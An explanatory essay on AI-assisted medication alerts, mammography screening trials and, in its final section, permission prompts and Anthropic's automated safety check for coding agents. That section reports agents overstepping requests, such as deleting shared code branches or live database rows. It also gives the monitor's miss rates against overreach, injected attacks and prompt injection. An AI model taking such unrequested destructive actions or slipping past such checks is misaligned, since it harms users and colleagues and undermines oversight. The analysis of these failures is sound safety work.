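Many hospitals have years of records showing which alerts doctors dismissed. A machine-learning model can use these records to predict which new alerts doctors are likely to override, and the software can hide them. AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* summarises a study at one medical centre in which such filtering could have reduced alerts by 54%.

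At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Siru Liu instead used a model to suggest changes to the alert rules. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes how she trained it on two years of responses to alerts and examined what its predictions depended on. Staff can read a proposed rule and reject it if it is unsafe, which is harder with a filter that makes a separate prediction for each alert.

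Other systems look for unusual orders instead of predicting overrides. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, published in May 2025, tested MedGuard, which looks for drugs that don't match the patient's recorded diagnoses. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. Some doctors only added a missing diagnosis, which improves the record but doesn't change the treatment. The study also had no control group.

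*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, from January 2026, describes a commercial system called MedAware at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules, and its alerts were five times as relevant and led to over eight times as many prescription changes. If the last figure is per alert, as seems likely, the old rules still led to about 12 times as many changes in total as MedAware. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, but the accuracy of MedAware's alerts doesn't measure how many dangers are no longer flagged. MedAware also finds problems that rules miss. In a Boston study, the existing software would not have raised 68% of MedAware's alerts.

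*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a 2024 review, found that only two of the studies it covered had put their AI systems into use on hospital wards. None had tested a model on data from outside the hospital that built it.

### Why overrides are poor training data

A model trained on overrides learns what doctors did, including their mistakes. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or carelessness, since it may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. Treating every override as proof that the alert was useless is also a mistake.

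Let $v$ be the share of alerts that are valid and $h$ the share of valid alerts that doctors override. If doctors also override every invalid alert, then

$$\text{override rate} = (1-v) + v\,h$$

The same override rate can come from bad alerts (a low $v$) or from doctors ignoring good ones (a high $h$). In the outpatient study in the table, about 29% of allergy alerts were valid, and doctors overrode about a fifth of those. About 91% of kidney alerts were valid, and doctors overrode three-quarters of those. These estimates assume that doctors were right whenever they accepted an alert. A model that hides alerts with a predicted override rate above 75% would treat the two groups alike, although it should hide most of the allergy alerts and keep most of the kidney alerts.

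If the software correctly predicts that a doctor would dismiss an alert, hiding it makes no difference to that order. But doctors may be dismissing kidney alerts partly because so many other alerts are useless. If the hospital removed only the useless ones, doctors might start to read the rest. A filter trained on their old habits would hide the kidney alerts too, and nobody could correct the mistake unless the software still showed a small random sample of the hidden alerts, which would add a few interruptions.

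Even overrides that follow a clear pattern are hard to interpret. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had a previous order for this type of drug, but 4% when the patient did not. They may have reasoned that the patient had tolerated the drug before. This reasoning is sensible if the dose is the same and any harm would have shown by now, but less sensible if the harm builds up slowly. Override rates also varied by specialty. Family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52% of the alerts, and emergency doctors 4%. A filter trained on these responses could learn to warn some specialties and not others about similar patients.

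Better labels would help. Pharmacists could judge a sample of alerts from the patients' charts, but at the teaching hospital's rate of 3.2%, they would have to review about 3,100 overrides to find 100 that called for a change. Labels could also come from patients' later health. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from overrides in the care of long-term conditions such as heart failure, where similar recommendations recur and their results become visible over weeks or months. A single prescription is much harder to judge by its results, because most patients come to no harm even after a bad decision.

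Software can identify false allergy alerts from the patient's history instead of the doctor's response. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for alerts about drugs that the patient has already tolerated. Software could also correct the allergy record itself, which *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* treats as a question of governance as well as technology. Correcting the record would prevent the same false alarm at every later visit, but a mistaken change would remove a warning that the patient needs. Future doctors would never see the alert, so they could not reconsider whether to override it.

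## AI in breast cancer screening

In breast cancer screening, radiologists read X-ray images (mammograms) of women without symptoms and recall those with suspicious images for further tests. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although only about 6 in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer. As with email, there is usually time for a second look, so software can mark images, sort them or prompt a radiologist to reconsider a decision. Later tests often show which judgement was right, unlike with most drug alerts.

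### The computer marks of the 2000s

The first widely used software, called computer-aided detection, only marked suspicious spots on the images. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required radiologists to interpret the images before seeing the marks and to keep their own findings even if the software hadn't marked them. In principle, the marks could therefore only add findings. In an early study, radiologists found 19.5% more cancers with the software, while the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

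In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a much larger study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 US sites, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly clear) fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, NEJM Clinician reports. That means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Radiologists went from recalling about 24 women for each cancer to recalling about 31. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, but the cancer detection rate didn't change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms read with and without the marks and also found no improvement in accuracy.

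The computer-aided detection software produced too many false marks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 experiment, used 120 difficult cases, including 31 women whose cancers had appeared after radiologists cleared their mammograms. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks per case. It marked 82% of the healthy cases but found the cancer site in only 16 of those 31 women. In another study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software marks.

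The marks did change what the 19 radiologists in the experiment decided. They identified cancer in 42% of their readings of cancer cases, up from 32%, but also recalled 24% of healthy cases, up from 17%. A standard measure from signal detection theory shows whether they had become better at telling the two apart or only readier to recall:

$$d' = z(\text{share of cancer cases identified}) - z(\text{share of healthy cases recalled})$$

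Here $z$ converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The result is about 0.5 both with and without the marks. The radiologists could therefore have done much the same without software, by recalling more women.

### How the MASAI trial sorts mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer software in a hybrid design:

1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
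2. Examinations with a score of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 go to two.
3. The radiologists read the images with the score and marks on suspicious areas available to them.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman.

The marks and scores are annotations, as they were in the 2000s. The sorting is partly automation, because the software removes the second reading without anyone confirming the decision.

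Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this design or to standard double reading. The detection rates in the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. The other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

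| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the new design, radiologists found more cancers without more false alarms, which the marks of the 2000s had not achieved. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower.

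Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matter because screening may have missed them. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), though the researchers presented these only as descriptive figures.

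The rise in sensitivity is easy to misread, because it depends on two numbers:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer interval cancers.

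Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Many of the other additional cancers were probably ones that the next screening would have found at a later stage. Some may have been overdiagnoses, which are cancers that would never have caused harm, and treating them exposes women to side effects without any benefit. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

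### What the sorting and the marks each contributed

The lower workload comes from sorting the examinations. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. At that rate, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% cut that almost exactly matches the trial's result.

The higher detection rate is harder to explain. Removing a second reader can't reveal a cancer by itself, so the marks and scores are the obvious candidates, but sorting can also change how radiologists read. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software version used in MASAI on Norwegian data and found that 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in MASAI, about 1 in 18 women with a score of 10 had a cancer found at screening,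 compared with about 1 in 1,100 of the rest. Radiologists who know they are reading scans from the high-risk group may look harder and recall women more readily. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this shift can happen without their noticing.

MASAI tested the AI's sorting and marks together against standard reading, so its results can't separate these explanations. A trial could separate them by having the AI sort examinations in both groups and showing its marks to readers in only one.

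### A prompt for radiologists who pass a suspicious scan

The German PRAIM study combined a label with a prompt. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every examination. Software from the German company Vara tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they opened the images.

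The software also identified highly suspicious examinations, but it didn't reveal them before the radiologist had read the images. An alert appeared only if the radiologist judged one of these examinations to be clear. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The researchers called this the safety net. The table shows its results in the AI group, in which at least one of the two radiologists used the software.

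| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations in the AI group | 260,739 | – |
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| A radiologist passed it and saw the prompt | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 48% |
| The woman was recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 | 38% |

About 1 in 11 prompts led to a cancer diagnosis, a high share for such a rare disease. Radiologists accepted almost half of the prompts, whereas doctors typically override about nine in ten drug interaction alerts. The radiologist read first, as the FDA had required for the older marks, so the order alone can't explain the better result. The old software put several marks on a typical case, but the German prompt appeared in fewer than 1 in 100 examinations, and only when the radiologist and the software disagreed.

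Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that triggered the safety net, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal and 30 seconds on the rest. They could reject the safety net's prompt, and did so 1,156 times. Nobody yet knows how many of the women in those cases had cancer, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out by following them for two to three years.

The 204 diagnoses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening detected 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group, so the prompt could account for most of the difference. A second radiologist also read each examination and could have flagged some of the 204 cancers anyway, so the paper's claim that they would otherwise have been missed may be slightly too strong.

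### What the German study leaves open

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the normal tag before choosing, so the two groups were not randomized. Some read all the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The control group therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious examinations than the AI group.

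The researchers learned of this habit during the study and changed their analysis. They adjusted for which radiologists had read each examination and whether it had a normal tag, and gave most weight to situations in which radiologists used both kinds of viewer. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
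| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The direction of the change makes sense for cancer detection, given which examinations the control group received. However, the adjustment works only if it covers every important reason for switching viewers. The researchers tested it by running the same analysis on a placebo comparison, where the correct answer was no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

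The kind of cancer also matters, because ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form, doesn't always become dangerous. It made up 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The prompt did better by this measure, since 142 of the 204 cancers found with it were invasive.

### When the displayed score is wrong

A radiologist who sees a score before reaching a judgement may adopt it even if the image contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Sánchez reviews a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

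| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. The experiment had no readings without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misgraded on their own. It also took place outside the clinic and scored exact grades instead of recall decisions.

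*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison, though for brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating 63% of the time without the marks and 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers could be due to chance.

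Some changes of mind are useful. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, found that some changed a grade because the software had pointed out something they had overlooked. But when they changed only their level of confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the software more than their own first judgement.

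In MASAI, most women's mammograms get a low AI risk score and are read by only one radiologist, who can see the score. If the score is wrong and the radiologist accepts it, no second reader can catch the error. The trial's results show that such errors didn't outweigh the benefits overall, but not how often they happened.

PRAIM avoids the problem for suspicious examinations by withholding the software's assessment until the radiologist has decided, but it shows the normal tag beforehand. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the tag may even be useful, by discouraging unnecessary recalls. The tag may also discourage necessary recalls. Among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. This difference is a reason to investigate the tag but not evidence against it, because the rates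 are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and some radiologists may have switched viewers when a tagged examination looked suspicious.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who get used to AI might also perform worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software draws boxes around possible growths on the live video. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards.

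A fall of a fifth would be serious if AI caused it. But the study compared two periods without a control group of doctors who never used AI, so it could not rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a reason for further research.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

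| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while using AI, but neither group's results afterwards differed significantly from its results before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the period with AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that range, although the two studies counted different growths.

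Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients in the same months that researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors work unaided again. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing from the software, may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian trial can't rule out skill loss among experienced doctors who do rely on AI.

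Neither study involved mammograms, and radiologists read still images rather than steering a camera. But the pattern seen in Poland would matter for a screening programme that used AI for some examinations or lost access to it during a fault. Programmes could check for it by having radiologists read a few examinations each month without the software.

### Reading with no radiologist

If examinations tagged normal almost never show cancer, a screening programme could stop having radiologists read them. In the AI group of PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or about 1 in 7,700. They recalled 1,905 women to find these cancers, or about 95 per cancer, compared with about 7 per cancer in the whole AI group. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, reading every examination tagged normal once would take about 1,700 hours.

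Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer readings. These estimates relied on the same adjustment as the main results.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested the idea on 31,301 women. The software cleared low-risk examinations by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% (Institut national du cancer). Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women (OncoDaily, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*), but recalls also rose by about 14% (Radiology Business, *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*). Every examination also went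 through standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone.

A less radical design replaces one of the two radiologists with software. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study found that AI and one radiologist detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Two radiologists still discussed the flagged examinations and made the final decision, and they were sceptical of the software. AuntMinnieEurope reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by AI and 14.2% of those flagged by a radiologist. Unless the software's flags were much less accurate than the radiologists', some of that scepticism may have led to missed cancers.

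| Study | Radiologists who read a low-risk examination | Change in cancers found | How the study compared the designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two | +18% | Radiologists chose when to use AI |
| MASAI | One | +29% | Random assignment |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One | +4% | Both designs on the same women |
| Córdoba | None | About +16% | Both designs on the same women |

The studies show that detection can rise while radiologists read less. The differences in detection can't be used to rank the designs, because the studies used different software and populations.

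Clearing examinations automatically makes software failures harder to notice. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's software at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. Its scores differed so much from those in earlier data that they had to reset the cut-offs. A screening programme that cleared low-risk examinations with an outdated cut-off might not discover the mistake until interval cancers appeared over the next two years. Radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared examinations, but at the German rate, they could find only one or two cancers in a sample of 10,000.

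Some medical software can already make a diagnosis without a specialist. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, software that screened for eye damage detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the condition. Both results met the targets agreed with the FDA.

Policy on mammograms is more cautious. New Italian guidelines recommend using AI to determine whether one or two radiologists read each examination, much as in MASAI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. The German screening programme doesn't accept AI as a replacement for a radiologist's reading, the radiologist Christiane Kuhl told AuntMinnieEurope. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review of studies published up to 2025, concluded that the evidence needed to replace radiologists didn't yet exist. The Córdoba trial has added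 some of that evidence, but no long-term results for women whose mammograms weren't read by a radiologist. A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites will compare several roles for AI in screening, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*.

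## Permission prompts in coding agents and the automated checks replacing them

In the Córdoba trial, radiologists still read every mammogram that the software had cleared. Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on the programmer's own computer, increasingly work without such human review. The usual safeguard has been a permission prompt before each risky command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems as of April 2026. In August, Anthropic made a second AI model the default reviewer in its coding agent, and OpenAI offers a similar option. With these options, a model makes most of the decisions that programmers used to make by answering prompts.

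### What the prompt shows and how users can reply

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The agent edits two files, installs a missing package and runs the tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, in manual mode Claude Code can read the project's files freely but must ask permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. This small job could produce four permission prompts, and a large one can produce dozens.

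Each prompt shows the command or file change. The user can allow it once, allow it and not be asked again about similar commands, or refuse. Prompts for shell commands can also let the user approve the command and switch to auto mode, which replaces most later prompts with an automated check.

The text of a command often reveals little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script, which looks routine but whose effect depends on code that the prompt doesn't show. Another example is a prompt from OpenAI's Codex for a dense one-line script that checks that a file exists, replaces a word in it and searches the result. One of the replies offered to the user would let Codex use the same text-replacement command again without asking.

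Users can also approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project without editing it and then describes what it intends to do. The user can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with changes. One decision then covers many steps, and the user makes it before the agent has done any of them.

### How auto mode works

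Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three levels of scrutiny:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run freely. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has set, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any code.
2. Edits inside the project folder run freely, because programmers can review and undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.
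3. A separate model reviews everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The separate model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it reasons through the same information step by step before deciding.

The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left these out because an agent can give a persuasive excuse for a bad action, and an attacker can plant instructions in a web page (a prompt injection). Including them also made the check worse at detecting overreach. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the check missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

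Many of the actions the check has to catch come from an agent doing too much while sincerely trying to help. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

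When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. The person is therefore the fallback for the software, unlike in cars, where the driver gets the first chance to respond before the automatic brakes. If nobody is there to answer, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent continues without it.

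Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and recent versions extend it to other plans.

### What the approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. In March the approval rate for prompts was 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of commands. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, because it shows that users of the same product do object to some requests, but plans also give them more to object to. A user may send back a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but they rarely have such a preference about a command to run the tests.

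Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without an automated check, these users' agents would often act unchecked.

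### The test with 1,053 testers

To compare people directly with the automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

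The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells of the table are calculated from these counts.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
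| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, the two together would have stopped

$$\frac{937 + 6}{1053} = 89.6\%$$

The testers would therefore have added only about half a percentage point to what the check achieved alone, partly because they rarely refused anything and partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. If they had spotted the check's 116 misses as often as they spotted the other commands, they would have stopped about 17 of them instead of 6.

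Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different testers and could partly reflect other differences between them. The earlier phone experiment found a change in the same direction, with students refusing fewer risky apps as the weeks passed.

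Even the early rate of 17% is far below the 37% at which asking became worthwhile in the calendar example, though the 37% threshold depended on invented utilities.

Several features of the test limit what it can show about ordinary work:

- The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have cost them nothing. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.
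- The planted commands were clearly dangerous. The results may not carry over to an action that is normally harmless but goes beyond what the user wanted.
- Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result.
- The test counted only misses. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the result means little without a false alarm rate.

The gap is large enough that some of these problems would not close it. If developers working on their own projects stopped such commands at four times the testers' rate, they would stop about 54%, still well below 89%. But this comparison is with how people typically respond to prompts, and someone who examines every command closely could do much better.

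Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

These sessions involved real work, but users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

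### What the check misses

The March evaluation reports the missing false alarm rate. It used 10,000 ordinary actions by agents at Anthropic, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions, the same trade-off as with a stricter fraud detector. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is an overreach. Out of 10,000 actions, the full check would block about 8 of the 10 overreaching ones and 40 harmless ones, so about 1 block in 6 would be correct. That rate would be poor for warnings shown to a person, but it is more tolerable here because the agent can usually recover from a false alarm with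 one retry, without involving the user.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% is still more relevant to everyday overreach than the 11% of planted commands that the check missed, because the 52 cases were things agents had tried to do on their own.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

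Wang and colleagues argue that better models can't fully solve this problem because the user's request often doesn't contain the answer. They conclude that people have to stay involved, and they cite as evidence that none of the 21 systems they studied used a model to check actions against the user's request. Auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent now do this, which weakens the evidence from industry practice but not the argument about missing information.

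The way Anthropic collected the 52 cases also complicates the comparison with people. Employees had refused some of the actions, and someone flagged others afterwards. So employees stopped some real overreach in their own work, and the check may have missed some of what they stopped. A person who knows the project and what they intended may add more than half a percentage point.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. In March it described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed every action carefully. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

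Outside firms have tested the check against deliberate attacks. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. It also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result.

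### Which decisions users keep

Users of auto mode can still require a prompt for particular commands. They can also state a limit in the conversation, such as not publishing changes yet, and the check blocks actions that would break the limit until they lift it. Claude Code sometimes shortens a long conversation, which can remove the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

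Some blocks apply even if the user wants the action. By default, the check should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This protects colleagues and customers whose data the user may not be entitled to share. An approval prompt can't protect them if the user approves the action.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies use the feature. It reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, usually runs three or four sessions at once, but switches back to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when he works on live systems, and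 a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

These customers' choices show where experienced users still want a prompt. All three kept prompts for actions that affect other people or are hard to reverse, and left the rest to the automated check. Anthropic chose these customers, so their experience isn't evidence of how safe auto mode is.

### How developers say they approve actions

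Two surveys from outside the companies help to explain the high approval rates. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 61% of this group still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

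The researchers suggest that code is easier to review because it exists and developers can return to it, whereas a permission prompt requires them to make a prediction in the middle of other work. In support of this, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to carelessly approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since those who approve freely may also run into more problems.

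Some of the habits developers reported are reasonable. A developer who approves a familiar test command at a glance takes little risk. The survey also didn't cover whether developers had set rules to approve some actions in advance.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at how people decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. People could choose more than one answer, and many varied their approach:

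| What changes the decision | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 77% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 64% |
| More willing to approve in an isolated environment | 82% |
| Less willing to approve if the request doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |

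These rules of thumb are sensible, but they work only if the user notices that a request is unusual. One interviewee stopped caring after a run of similar requests. Another said that under a tight deadline he read nothing and only tested the result.

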